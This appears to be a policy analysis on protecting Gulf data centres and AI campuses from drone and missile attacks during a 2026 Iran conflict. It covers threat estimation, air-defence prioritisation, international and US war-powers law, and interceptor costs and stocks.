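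Who can reach a site varies within the Gulf. Iran has hit sites in the UAE and Bahrain. Saudi Arabia has also had to deal with the Houthis, the Iran-aligned movement in Yemen, who sharply increased their attacks on the kingdom this autumn. Those attacks caused many casualties and forced Riyadh to postpone its main investment conference. The Houthis seized more of Yemen's Red Sea coast in September, according to Al Jazeera. A planner in Riyadh therefore has to estimate the intentions of two attackers, and an agreement between Washington and Tehran might bind only Iran.

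The planner can assume that a few drones are enough to damage a data centre. Reports differ on whether missiles hit any, but drones did all the damage that Amazon has described in detail. Joe Dominguez, chief of the American power company Constellation, asked Axios who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could take out. His figures are approximate, and a drone still has to get through the defences, which stopped at least the weapon whose debris fell on Oracle's building. But any attacker able to send many drones over a border still belongs on the list of those who can reach the site.

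An attacker's purpose determines which sites it would choose. An attacker trying to disrupt military work will look for the buildings that do it, so an operator can lower that risk by keeping such work out. An attacker trying to punish the United States needs only a building with an American name on it. Coercion works best against the projects the host cares about most, such as Stargate UAE, and the attacker gains by threatening first and striking only if the threat fails. Iran's record fits punishment and coercion better than disruption. Iran never showed what military work it had interrupted, and since April it has mostly made conditional threats. Keeping the Pentagon's data out of a Gulf site is sensible, but it probably won't stop Iran from treating the site as a target.

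The attacks of 2026 came with little warning. The first strikes came one day after the war began, and no published list had alerted Amazon. The Guards gave about a day's notice before the April strikes, which is enough time to evacuate staff, start copying data and alert air-defence crews, but not to deliver a missile battery or bury a transformer. Rezaei's threats are conditional, so the clearest signal to watch is a return to large-scale American strikes on Iran. President Trump raised that possibility again in mid-October.

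The planner then estimates the expected loss by multiplying the chance that war resumes, the chance that it brings a hit on this site, and the length of the outage. The chance of a hit is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on which sites are used for comparison. It was about 3 percent among all Gulf data centres, but two in three among Amazon's three zones in the UAE. If, for illustration, the chance of renewed war within a year is 30 percent, the yearly chance of a hit is about 1 percent on the first comparison and 20 percent on the second. With an outage of six and a half months, the expected loss is two days of service a year on the first and nearly six weeks on the second.

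The higher figure is biased because its comparison case, Amazon, was chosen after Iran had singled the company out. Microsoft, Google and Oracle also had sites on Iran's lists, and nobody has confirmed a hit on any of their Gulf data centres. But Iran has shown Stargate UAE in a video and threatened its owner by name, and the campus is close to an air base that Iran has already attacked. For that site, an estimate nearer to 20 percent than to 1 percent seems right, assuming a 30 percent chance of war. A planner who thinks war is less likely should scale the estimate down in proportion.

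Gulf investors and governments seem to be making a similar judgement. Insurance costs have risen sharply, and Tahir Gok, a consultant on Middle Eastern data centres, told EnterpriseAM that several developers' boards had grown more cautious about investing further in the region. Construction has generally continued, however. Unnamed sources told Reuters that the UAE is considering building underground, making buildings blast-resistant and dispersing its campus, so its planners apparently think another attack is likely enough to justify paying for protection.

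Winter-Levy told reporters that he expects such attacks to spread beyond the Middle East (quoted in Kahn 2026). One war cannot prove that, but other states have now seen a few drones put two cloud regions out of service for half a year. Anyone planning a site within reach of a hostile neighbour can ask the same four questions about it.

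## Choosing which facilities to cover and on what legal basis

The six Gulf monarchies have well over a hundred working data centres, and no protecting state has enough air-defence batteries to guard them all. A protecting state therefore has to choose which ones to defend. It also needs a legal basis for doing so, because international law limits when one state may use force to defend a building on another's territory, and national law limits who may give the order.

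### How air-defence planners rank assets

Military planners face this shortage in every campaign. Under *JP 3-01*, the US joint manual on countering air and missile threats, staff officers first draw up a critical asset list, which ranks the things the campaign depends on. The air-defence commander then allocates the available batteries, ships and fighters to assets on that list. The assets that receive cover make up the defended asset list, which the overall commander approves.

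Planners rank each asset by three factors:

- Criticality is the harm that losing the asset would do to the mission.
- Vulnerability combines how easily an enemy can find and damage the asset with how long recovery would take. Planners also consider whether something else could do the same job in the meantime.
- Threat is the probability that a capable enemy will attack the asset, which planners judge from the enemy's intentions, weapons and past behaviour.

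A commercial data centre would usually score low on criticality, because an air campaign can do without it. The manual's sample lists contain air bases, seaports, fleet areas, ground forces, command posts and population centres. But planners also recognise "high-value geopolitical assets", whose loss could destabilise a coalition or give the enemy a propaganda victory, and a flagship AI campus might qualify as one. Civilian authorities would have to nominate it, as they do other non-military assets of this kind. *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* (Rough, 2025) argued before the war that American doctrine has no fully defined model for infrastructure that companies own and the armed forces depend on.

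Commanders revise the defended list as the campaign changes phase, as they lose batteries and as interceptors run low. In the manual's samples, population centres rank third in two phases and fifth in another. A public promise to defend a named site limits commanders' freedom to revise the list, and may force them to keep a battery at a data centre when an air base needs it more.

Listing a site can also widen a war. If the air-defence commander cannot defend an asset adequately, the manual advises recommending attacks on the weapons that threaten it. Adding data centres to the list without adding interceptors would therefore give commanders a continuing reason to recommend bombing launch sites in the attacker's country.

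Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, commanders may assign short-range guns and counter-drone systems to assets on neither list. Drones caused the damage Amazon described in March, so these weapons could still usefully protect a site that ranks too low for a Patriot battery.

### Ranking two invented sites

Suppose an American company runs two sites in the same Gulf state. One is a 500 MW campus that trains frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, and has few local customers. The other is a 30 MW cloud zone that hosts systems for four banks, the government payroll and the national identity system. Both sites are large and unfortified, and the attacker has named the company as a target, so they face the same threat.

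Each score in the table is a criticality rating multiplied by a vulnerability rating, both on a scale of 1 to 5. All the ratings are invented. Real planners weigh the two factors according to the commander's aims.

| Site and its backup | Criticality to protecting state | Criticality to host | Vulnerability | Score for protecting state | Score for host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training campus, no spare cluster | 5 | 3 | 5 | 25 | 15 |
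| Training campus, spare cluster elsewhere | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Cloud zone, no copies abroad | 2 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Cloud zone, tested copies abroad | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

If there is no backup, the protecting state puts the campus first and the host puts the cloud zone first. Losing the cloud zone would leave the host unable to pay its civil servants, while losing the campus would mean losing some prestige and investment. If the two governments share one stock of interceptors, they will disagree about where to put them.

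If the banks and ministries copy their data abroad, the host's score for the cloud zone falls to 10, below its 15 for the campus, and both governments rank the campus first. Copies are cheap compared with an air-defence battery, although the host may first have to relax rules that keep such data in the country. The campus has no equally cheap backup, because a spare 500 MW cluster would cost billions of dollars and its owner would be unlikely to leave it idle. Air defence is therefore better used at the campus, provided that the banks and ministries have actually made their copies.

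Changing one rating can change the ranking. For example, a host whose economic plans depend on the campus might rate it 5, and the two sites without backup would then tie at 25.

The table also leaves out the operator, which bears the cost of the wrecked building and may try to pass it on. A blog post published by Leeds Beckett University (2026) counts 2,660 international investment agreements in force and discusses whether companies could use them to claim compensation for such damage. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) explains that these treaties typically oblige the host to take reasonable care to protect foreign investments, but that national security exceptions may defeat a claim in wartime. A host that had turned down an offer of air defence might find it harder to show that it took reasonable care.

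### When a shared data centre is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict allows attacks on military objectives but not on civilian objects. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies the accepted test to the March strikes. Under that test, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or disabling it offers a definite military advantage at the time. An attacker in doubt must treat the object as civilian.

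Whether a data centre meets the test depends mostly on its current and planned use. One that stores military intelligence or runs military AI meets it, but one that holds only park rangers' personnel files does not, even if the army employs the rangers.

A data centre is a lawful target only if the building itself serves the military, so its operator's contract with an army isn't enough. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept (2026) that a centre supporting the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, the Pentagon's cloud contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, is targetable. His view fits the Just Security analysis if he meant only the sites that handle the Pentagon's work. The Pentagon generally requires contractors to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises, so an ordinary Amazon building in the Gulf probably held little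 of it.

Under this test, a training campus is a target if it is retraining or running models for military operations, or will almost certainly do so. Having trained a model that an army later uses doesn't make the campus a target, because destroying it would no longer hinder the army.

The prevailing view is that a building serving both soldiers and civilians is a lawful target as a whole. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the attacker must still count the damage to civilian servers inside and refrain from attacking if that damage would be excessive compared with the military gain. The United States and Israel hold that an attacker need not count that damage when it cannot hit one part of the building without the rest. This is awkward for the United States as a protecting state, because under the US reading Iran could disregard every civilian server in such a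 building if it also did some work for the Pentagon.

Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, give civilians more protection than either view. They argue that even if the American military had been using the Amazon sites, bombing them might have been indiscriminate, because a drone cannot pick out the military servers. They draw on a rule in the Tallinn Manual, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations, against damaging a mostly civilian data centre when more focused means are available. A hacker often has such means but a drone crew usually doesn't, so the rule is a poor fit for drone strikes. Applying it to them would also let an army shield its computers from bombing by renting space among civilians. Moffet and Travers recognise that danger and insist that states must physically separate military data centres from civilian ones.

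Lawyers agree that civilian inconvenience doesn't count in the assessment, so customers' trouble reaching their bank accounts would matter only if it led to physical harm such as hunger. Losing medical services that affect people's health would count. The hypothetical cloud zone would therefore gain more legal protection from a hospital among its customers than from its four banks. But an attacker has to weigh only the effects it can foresee, and outsiders rarely know whose systems a building runs. Hickey and colleagues advise companies to publicise the civilian nature of their sites and the harm an attack would do.

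Iranian state television said the March strikes were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy, but an attacker has to establish that role before it attacks. Moffet and Travers consider the strikes likely war crimes. The Just Security analysis concludes only that they were unlawful if the sites had no military use, which public information cannot settle. It is harder for Washington to complain because, according to Moffet and Travers, American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on March 5. Moffet and Travers found too little information to judge whether those strikes were lawful.

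### Whether an attack on a company is an attack on its home state

An unlawful strike on a data centre does not by itself entitle another state to use force. Article 51 of the UN Charter permits self-defence after an "armed attack", either by the victim state or by states that come to its aid. When drones hit an American company's building in the UAE, the United States has to establish which state was the victim.

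The closest precedent also comes from the Gulf. In October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq war, a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, in Kuwaiti waters. In April 1988 a mine damaged the American warship Samuel B. Roberts. The US Navy responded to each incident by attacking Iranian oil platforms. Iran sued, and the International Court of Justice (2003) found in the Oil Platforms case that neither response was lawful self-defence, although it rejected Iran's claim for reparation on other grounds.

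The court's finding on another ship, the Texaco Caribbean, matters most for data centres. The ship was American-owned but did not fly the American flag, and the court held that an attack on it was not in itself an attack on the United States. A data centre has no flag and stands on the host's land. By analogy, a strike on an Amazon data centre in the UAE is an attack on the UAE, whoever owns the building.

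The court also reserves the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. Drones that disable a cloud region for months, as part of a barrage of hundreds of missiles and drones, very probably qualify as an armed attack on the host. A single drone that lands beside a building and cuts its power might not qualify.

American governments have long held that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence, a position few other governments accept. They also claim a right to protect American citizens abroad, so Washington would have a better legal argument for self-defence if an attack killed American engineers than if it destroyed American servers.

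Stationing soldiers at the site gives the protecting state a much firmer claim to self-defence. In the Oil Platforms case, the International Court of Justice did not exclude that the mining of a single warship could be enough to justify self-defence, so an attack on an American battery guarding a campus might count as an attack on the United States itself. To gain that legal position, the protecting state has to accept that its soldiers would serve as a tripwire force.

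A state that claims self-defence has to prove who attacked it, and the United States failed partly for lack of evidence. It had no fragments of the missile that hit the Sea Isle City, and the judges found its satellite images unclear. A Kuwaiti officer testified ten years later that he had seen a missile pass overhead, but not its launch or impact. The court gave little weight to a threat Iran's president had made three months before the attack, or to published reports blaming Iran, since many reports can derive from one source. The evidence for the March 2026 strikes is better because the Revolutionary Guards claimed them. A protecting state should still collect debris and radar tracks on the first day after any future strike, in case the attacker denies it.

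Any response must also be necessary and proportionate. The United States had complained to Iran repeatedly about mines but never about military activity on the platforms, and the court took this as a sign that attacking them was unnecessary. It thought the 1987 response might have been proportionate if it had been necessary. It found the 1988 operation disproportionate because it also destroyed two Iranian frigates, after a mine had damaged one American ship and killed nobody.

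### What the host has to declare and request

If the host state is the one attacked, the protecting state has to rely on collective self-defence. The main conditions come from a case about American support for rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The United States defended that support as help for El Salvador and other neighbours of Nicaragua, but the judges rejected this defence by twelve votes to three, according to the International Court of Justice's *Summaries of Judgments, Advisory Opinions and Orders*.

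The International Court of Justice (1986) held that states have no right to a collective armed response to acts that fall short of an armed attack. The victim must itself conclude and declare that it has suffered one, and another state may not act on its own assessment. In the 1986 case, El Salvador declared itself the victim of an armed attack only long after the American operations began. The victim must also ask for help, a condition the court repeated in the Oil Platforms case.

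Gulf governments may hesitate to make such a declaration. Dubai first denied the Oracle claim. A host that plays down an attack to reassure investors leaves its protector without a legal basis for responding. A protection agreement can name the official who makes the declaration and the channel for the request. A blanket request signed in advance would probably not be enough, because the host has to judge each attack individually.

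In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice accepted that a state commits an armed attack if it sends an armed group to carry out violence on a large enough scale, but found that supplying the group with weapons is not an armed attack. If the Houthis hit a Saudi data centre with Iranian-made drones, Riyadh could ask for help against the Houthis, but the drones' origin alone would not justify strikes on Iran.

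Any American claim also depends on how the war with Iran began. According to a separate Just Security primer on targeting, the American and Israeli campaign itself broke the Charter's ban on force. If so, a host that stayed out of the campaign would have the clearest claim to receive help. The UAE has joined strikes on Iran's weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military forms first bilateral AI task force with United Arab Emirates* (2026), so its claim would depend partly on whether it did so before or after Iran first attacked it.

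### Who in the protecting state must agree

The protecting state's own law determines who may order the use of force, even when the host has asked for help. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander-in-chief. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 lists three grounds on which a president may send forces into hostilities, and an attack on a company's building abroad is not one of them. The grounds are a declaration of war, a specific statute, or an attack on the United States, its territories or its armed forces.

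Under the War Powers Resolution, the president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and end the operation within 60 days unless Congress approves it, with up to 30 more days for a safe withdrawal. The president also cannot infer authority from a treaty unless Congress has passed a law that specifically grants it, so a ratified treaty to defend Emirati data centres would not be enough under the Resolution. The Major Defense Partnership between the United States and the UAE is not even a treaty alliance, as DefenseScoop notes.

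Presidents of both parties have disputed these limits and ordered strikes without Congress's approval when they judged that important national interests were at stake and that the operation was too limited to count as a war. A president could make the same case for one retaliatory strike after an attack on a data centre, but less easily for months of air defence under fire. The Resolution also covers troops who accompany or coordinate foreign forces in combat, so American advisers with an Emirati battery could start the 60-day clock. Administrations have often argued that intermittent or defensive fire doesn't amount to hostilities.

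Other possible protectors have different rules. France, which has a base in Abu Dhabi, lets its government send forces abroad but requires parliament's approval to keep them there beyond four months. German governments need the Bundestag's consent for armed missions. A British prime minister can act alone, though by custom the House of Commons usually gets to debate first. If a parliament has to vote after an attack, help for the host country will probably be delayed and could be refused.

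### Military work on a commercial site

In July 2026 CENTCOM (2026), the US military command for the Middle East, announced Task Force Talon Synapse, a joint effort with the UAE to speed up military uses of AI. About 20 American and Emirati specialists in Abu Dhabi are to work on AI applications for intelligence support, protecting critical infrastructure and monitoring the region. The two governments had not yet signed the memorandum behind the task force, but the UAE's embassy in Washington said on August 21 that it had launched, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE-US military AI task force launches after years of joint technology testing* (2026).

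Neither government has said where the task force will run its software. Speaking to DefenseScoop, a former senior American defence official asked which networks it would use, at what level of classification, and how it would protect them from Iranian cyberattacks. A commercial site in the UAE is plausible, because military AI that must respond within seconds works better near its users, and because Sheikh Tahnoun, who discussed the idea with CENTCOM's commander last year, also controls G42, the company leading the Abu Dhabi campus.

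Moving such work onto the campus would make the campus more valuable to the American military but reduce its legal protection. Air-defence planners could rank it by its role in the mission, without waiting for politicians to nominate it. Iran could lawfully treat the buildings where the work is done as targets and, on the American reading of the law, could ignore the other customers in them. The announcement alone has neither effect, because the military use must be actual or almost certain and must take place in the building Iran attacks.

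The host would keep its right of self-defence even if the campus became a lawful target, because Iran could obey the rules on targeting and still break the separate rules on going to war.

Stationing guards and air-defence crews at a data centre is less of a legal problem than hosting military computing there. In the Oil Platforms case, the United States argued that Iran's platforms gathered intelligence and relayed military messages, an argument similar to the one Iran now makes about Amazon's data centres. The court was not persuaded that a limited military presence made the platforms military installations. An enemy may lawfully attack an air-defence battery beside a data centre, but the battery's presence should not make the server halls a lawful target.

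Governments can avoid much of the legal risk by keeping military computing in separate buildings, and the law requires them to take such precautions where feasible. South Korea runs a data centre solely for its armed forces. North Korean hackers broke into it in 2016 and took about 235 gigabytes of classified files, according to Rough. Civilian data and services were unaffected, according to the Just Security analysis. Amazon makes self-contained modular data centres for the Pentagon. Where separation is impossible, an army can at least stay out of buildings that serve hospitals and banks.

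Separating military from civilian computing can leave armed forces with less capacity. Israel, for example, has argued that commercial clouds give its forces computing power they could not otherwise get. Hickey and colleagues point out that when a government buys a standard commercial service, the company may be able to separate the government's work from other customers' only at the level of the individual user. Software barriers between customers don't protect against a drone strike, because the customers still share the same machines. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*, concludes that shared hosting, once a source of efficiency, becomes a liability when a facility contributes meaningfully to military activity.

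A protecting state could agree to cover a site only if the operator keeps military work out of it and lets an outside auditor confirm this. Iran might attack anyway, but it would have a weaker legal excuse. If the task force needs computers in the UAE, they could go in modular units at Al Dhafra Air Base, which Iran can already treat as a military objective.

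## Air and missile defence for a data centre campus

A state that agrees to defend a campus in the Gulf has to plan for ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and cheap drones, possibly on the same night. These weapons fly so differently that no single defence handles them all well. Defenders therefore combine several kinds of interceptor (missiles, drones or shells) in layers, so that a weapon that gets past one layer meets another. Planners call a weapon that gets past every layer a leaker.

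### Why one system cannot stop everything

A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first minute or two and then coasts to its target in a high arc. One fired from Iran at Abu Dhabi arrives within minutes and covers the last 100 km in well under a minute. The defender needs a powerful radar to detect it high above the ground and an interceptor fast enough to hit it there.

Cruise missiles and drones fly low, so the Earth's curvature prevents a radar on the ground from detecting them until they come over the horizon. The distance in kilometres at which that happens is roughly 4.12 × (√a + √b), where a is the height of the antenna and b the height of the object, both in metres. With the antenna at 10 m, a Shahed, a propeller-driven Iranian drone that explodes when it hits its target, comes into view 42 km away if it is flying at a height of 50 m. At about 185 km/h, it takes almost 14 minutes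 to arrive. A cruise missile flying at a height of 30 m and a speed of perhaps 900 km/h comes into view at 36 km and arrives in under two and a half minutes. Hills and buildings shorten both distances.

The upper layer in the Gulf is THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense), an American system whose interceptors collide with ballistic missiles high in the atmosphere or above it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) System* (2026) puts its reach at 150 to 200 km. That is more than the distance between Abu Dhabi and Dubai, so one battery could help protect both, although the area it can defend is smaller than its reach suggests and depends on where the missile comes from. THAAD cannot intercept cruise missiles or drones, which fly too low.

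Patriot, also American, intercepts at lower altitudes and can hit ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, aircraft and drones. Its PAC-2 interceptors explode near their targets and suit aircraft and cruise missiles, while its smaller PAC-3 interceptors collide with their targets and are used mainly against ballistic missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026), Patriot is primarily a point defence, meaning it protects one particular place. Its radar can detect targets more than 100 km away, but published estimates put a PAC-3's range against ballistic missiles at a few tens of kilometres. A battery next to Stargate UAE would probably cover the campus and Al Dhafra Air Base, but not Dubai.

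A Patriot crew can shoot down a Shahed drone, but only with a missile that costs perhaps a hundred times as much. Gulf states have been looking for cheaper defences, and the Korean news agency Newspim (2026) reports that they now use attack helicopters, fighter jets, anti-aircraft guns and electronic jammers. All of these have limits. Jets have to land and refuel, guns reach only a few kilometres, and jamming a drone's satellite navigation may not save a building several hundred metres long if the drone is already flying straight at it.

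### Batteries, crews and the time it takes to move them

The battery is the basic unit of air defence, with its own radar, launchers and control post. A THAAD battery has about 90 soldiers, six truck-mounted launchers and 48 interceptors. A Patriot battery also has about 90 soldiers, though the Congressional Research Service notes that three of them can operate it in combat. It has eight launchers, according to Fortune (2022). Each launcher carries 4 to 16 interceptors, depending on the type.

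| Unit | What it can stop | Crew | Interceptors ready to fire | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THAAD battery | Ballistic missiles | About 90 | 48 | 150 to 200 km |
| Patriot battery | Ballistic and cruise missiles, aircraft, drones | About 90 | 32 to 128 | A few tens of km against ballistic missiles |
| Avenger, a US Army vehicle with Stinger missiles | Drones, helicopters, some cruise missiles | 2 or 3 | 8 | Under 10 km |
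| Team with interceptor drones | Slow drones | A handful | As many as the team brings | Several km |

Short-range units look cheap in this table, but a large site needs many of them. The Abu Dhabi campus covers about 26 square kilometres. If it were a circle, its fence would be 18 km long. With four positions spaced evenly along the fence, each with a reach of 5 km, at least two could fire at a drone crossing it at any point. With one Avenger at each position, a swarm arriving from one side could meet as few as 16 missiles. The defender would have to stop the rest of a large swarm with guns, jammers, aircraft or interceptor drones.

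The US Army has 15 Patriot battalions, or about 60 batteries if each battalion has the standard four, and plans to add three battalions between 2029 and 2031. It has eight THAAD batteries. Keeping one battery abroad permanently usually requires about three, because one is training to take over and another is recovering from its tour. A commitment to keep a THAAD battery permanently at a single campus would therefore occupy about three of the eight.

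Moving a battery takes many flights. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, told Congress in April 2025 that it had taken 73 C-17 transport flights to move one Patriot battalion to the Middle East, or roughly 18 per battery. A THAAD battery can arrive fairly quickly when it has priority. The Pentagon announced on October 13, 2024 that it was sending one to Israel, and the defence secretary said eight days later that it was in place. Soldiers can install a battery-sized Patriot unit in less than an hour, according to Military Wiki's volunteer-edited *MIM 104 Patriot*.

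Eight days is still too slow, because Iran gave at most about a day's notice before its 2026 strikes on Amazon. A protecting state that wants its own crews to stop the first salvo has to station them there in peacetime.

Selling a battery to the host takes far longer than deploying one. The Patriots Switzerland requested may arrive four to five years late, and Denmark cancelled its request in favour of a French-Italian system, partly because that would arrive sooner. The host's soldiers also have to learn to use the battery. Ukrainian crews, who already had experience with Soviet-built air defences, trained on Patriot for about ten weeks in early 2023. CSIS's *Patriot to Ukraine* warned that a single battery would cover only a limited area and cost a lot to keep supplied.

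### Prices and yearly output

A PAC-3 interceptor costs about $4 million and takes Lockheed Martin 24 to 30 months to build, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saudi Arabia turns to Ukraine, South Korea and others to counter attacks* (2026). The company can make slightly more than 600 a year and has a contract to raise that to more than 2,000 by the end of 2030. A THAAD interceptor costs $12 million to $12.7 million. Lockheed has another contract to quadruple THAAD output to almost 400 a year, which implies current output of about 100.

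Buyers often pay more than these prices suggest. Saudi Arabia's order for 730 PAC-3 missiles costs $9 billion, or more than $12 million each, because foreign sales packages normally include launcher equipment, spares and support. Battery prices vary even more. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Moves Missile Defenses to Middle East* puts a THAAD battery at about $1 billion, while an American Enterprise Institute estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service is $2.73 billion. The estimates differ mainly because they count different numbers of missiles. The larger one includes 192 interceptors at $12.7 million each, or $2.44 billion in total. With the standard 48 interceptors, it falls to about $900 million.

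A four-battery Patriot battalion with the newest radar and command network costs an estimated $1.792 billion to buy, or roughly $450 million per battery, without a full stock of missiles.

Interceptor drones cost much less than PAC-3 missiles. Ukrainian makers sell small ones that chase and ram Shaheds for a few thousand dollars each, and Ukrainian officials have claimed deliveries of around a thousand a day. Even if the true figure is several times lower, Ukraine makes more of them in a week than Lockheed makes PAC-3s in a year. They cannot catch missiles, but using them against drones lets a Patriot battery save its interceptors for missiles.

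### An illustrative attack on one campus

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker fires 20 ballistic missiles at a campus and the defender fires two interceptors at each one. Each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, regardless of whether the others hit or miss.

If the defender fires two interceptors at each missile and each interceptor has a 20 percent chance of missing, a missile has a 4 percent chance of getting through (0.2 × 0.2). In an attack of 20 missiles, the expected number that get through is 0.8, and the chance that none does is 0.96^20, or about 44 percent. The defender fires 40 interceptors, which cost $160 million if they are PAC-3s.

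| Interceptors per missile | Interceptors fired | Cost at $4 million each | Expected leakers | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | $80 million | 4 | 1% |
| 2 | 40 | $160 million | 0.8 | 44% |
| 3 | 60 | $240 million | 0.16 | 85% |

A defence that destroys 96 percent of the missiles on average still leaves a 56 percent chance that at least one lands. For a data centre, that chance may matter more than the interception rate, because even a near miss can disrupt it. A drone that missed Amazon's building in Bahrain still cut its power.

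A defender with more time can use fewer interceptors by firing one at each missile, checking the result, and firing again only if it missed. Against 20 missiles, this takes 24 interceptors on average and still lets through 0.8 missiles. Lockheed staff told the Los Angeles Times that crews normally fire two and then look, because a fast missile rarely leaves time for the slower method. Layered defences can also reduce the number of interceptors needed somewhat. If THAAD fires one interceptor at each missile and Patriot fires one at each survivor, the defender again uses about 24. But the 20 THAAD interceptors alone cost about $254 million, more than the 40 PAC-3s needed to fire two at each missile, and far fewer are in stock.

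If an attacker sends 100 drones and the defender takes one shot at each, with a 90 percent chance of success per shot, ten drones get through on average, and the chance of stopping all of them is about 1 in 38,000. This defence would cost $400 million with PAC-3s, or $500,000 with interceptor drones at an assumed $5,000 each.

Cheap interceptor drones also make extra shots affordable. If the defender can fire a second time at the ten survivors, the expected number of attacking drones that get through falls to one, and the chance that none do rises to 37 percent. A third round raises that chance to 90 percent and brings the total to about 111 interceptors. The defender has time for several attempts against a slow drone if the outermost sensors detect it early enough.

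For a single attack, the owner of a data centre would compare the price of the interceptors with the damage they prevent. Critics of missile defence often compare it with the price of the weapons destroyed, which is much lower, but that comparison makes sense for a long war in which each side tries to exhaust the other. Going by the size of Humain's chip loan, the chips for a 200 MW site would cost roughly $2.3 billion, so it would be worth spending $160 million on 40 PAC-3s to stop nearly all of 20 missiles. Supply is the problem, because 40 PAC-3s are about three and a half weeks of the factory's entire output.

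### What breaks the assumptions

The assumption that interceptors fail independently is the weakest, because all those in a battery depend on the same radar. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the radar is out of action when the missiles arrive. The chance that none gets through falls only from 44 to 42 percent, but the expected number that get through more than doubles, from 0.8 to 1.76, because all 20 land if the radar is out. An attacker can raise the chance of an outage by striking the radar first. A faulty batch of interceptors or a crew that misidentifies a whole group of targets would have the same effect.

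An attacker can also send more weapons than a battery has interceptors to stop. An attack that takes forty interceptors to defeat would exceed the load of a Patriot battery that carries four to a launcher, and the crew has to reload before the next attack. Older Patriot radars cover only about a third of the horizon at a time, so cruise missiles can fly around their coverage. Sasca Bruchmann of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that Houthi crews in Yemen have missiles with enough range to detour through places where Saudi Arabia has no sensors.

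A missile or drone that gets through the defences doesn't always hit anything important, especially on a campus that is mostly open ground. If only one in four of those that get through strikes a vital building or substation, the chance of escaping serious damage rises from 44 to 82 percent against the 20 missiles, but only to about 8 percent against the 100 drones. Operators can improve these odds by hardening and spreading out their equipment.

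When an interceptor hits a drone above a data centre campus, the wreckage still falls on the site, as happened to the Oracle building in Dubai. The defender therefore needs to place its short-range weapons well outside the fence.

### What the UAE counted

The UAE has published the most useful record of the 2026 war. In the first week, its defence ministry reported how many weapons it detected as well as how many it destroyed, so outsiders could work out the share that got through. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026), in the defence publication Janes, reports the figures for the first day, the Emirati state news agency WAM those for March 2, and Kurdistan24's *UAE Says Iran Has Launched 205 Missiles and 1,184 Drones* those for March 6.

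| Ministry total up to | Ballistic missiles detected | Ballistic missiles intercepted | Drones detected | Drones intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 28 | 137 | 132 | 209 | 195 |
| March 2 | 174 | 161 | 689 | 645 |
| March 6 | 205 | 190 | 1,184 | 1,110 |

According to the March 6 figures, Emirati forces intercepted 94 percent of the drones, and 74 drones fell inside the country. Of the 15 ballistic missiles they did not intercept, 13 fell into the sea and two on land. They also reported destroying all eight cruise missiles, though WAM said these caused some collateral damage.

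The drone figures fit the illustrative calculation well and show that a high interception rate gives the owner of a single building little assurance. By the end of March 2, 44 drones had come down in the UAE, and at least two had hit Amazon's buildings. At a 94 percent interception rate, an attacker who sends only twelve drones at a site has a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one through.

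The ministry's total for ballistic missiles is not enough to calculate each interceptor's success rate, because the ministry did not publish how many interceptors its crews fired. If the crews fired two at each missile they engaged, and ignored the 13 missiles that fell into the sea because they were harmless, each interceptor succeeded about 90 percent of the time. If the crews fired at those 13 and missed, the rate was about 73 percent. The assumed 80 percent lies between these two figures but is not a measurement.

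A state that sizes its defence of a campus by the average daily rate of attack would run out of interceptors on the heaviest day. Two-thirds of the ballistic missiles fired at the UAE in that first week arrived on the first day. At two interceptors for each of that day's 137 missiles, the UAE would have needed 274, more than twice what a fully loaded Patriot battery carries and nearly six times the load of a THAAD battery.

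By mid-March, the ministry had switched to publishing the number of weapons its forces had "engaged", without a figure for those that got through. *Iran conflict 2026* (Barton, 2026), also in Janes, gives 433 ballistic missiles, 1,977 drones and 19 cruise missiles up to March 31. The latest official total, in Khaleej Times' *Armed Forces honoured* (2026), is 705 ballistic missiles, 2,875 drones and 37 cruise missiles intercepted, but the government did not state which dates it covers. These later figures show how heavily Iran attacked, but not whether the defence got better or worse. A host that wants outside help should share its full count, including leakers, with the protecting state, even if it withholds the number of leakers from the public.

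Other Gulf states faced fewer weapons than the UAE. An IISS report summarised in Báo Mới's *Vì sao các nước vùng Vịnh phải xem xét lại hệ thống* counts 4,670 drones and more than 1,400 ballistic missiles fired at twelve countries before the April 8 ceasefire, nearly half of them at the UAE. It estimates damage to energy infrastructure at up to $58 billion, although defenders stopped most of the weapons. More than 1,000 weapons were aimed at Saudi Arabia in the first two months, and officials put the total for the Gulf at over 7,000 in nine months.

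### Interceptor stocks after the fighting

US forces fired between 1,060 and 1,430 of their roughly 2,330 Patriot interceptors in the 39 days before the April ceasefire, according to CSIS estimates in Newsroom America's *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026). By late July, CSIS estimated that between 759 and 827 were left, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). For THAAD interceptors, the earlier estimate starts from a stock of about 360 and the later one from 452, of which 234 to 278 remained. The real numbers are secret, but all the estimates point to a very large drop.

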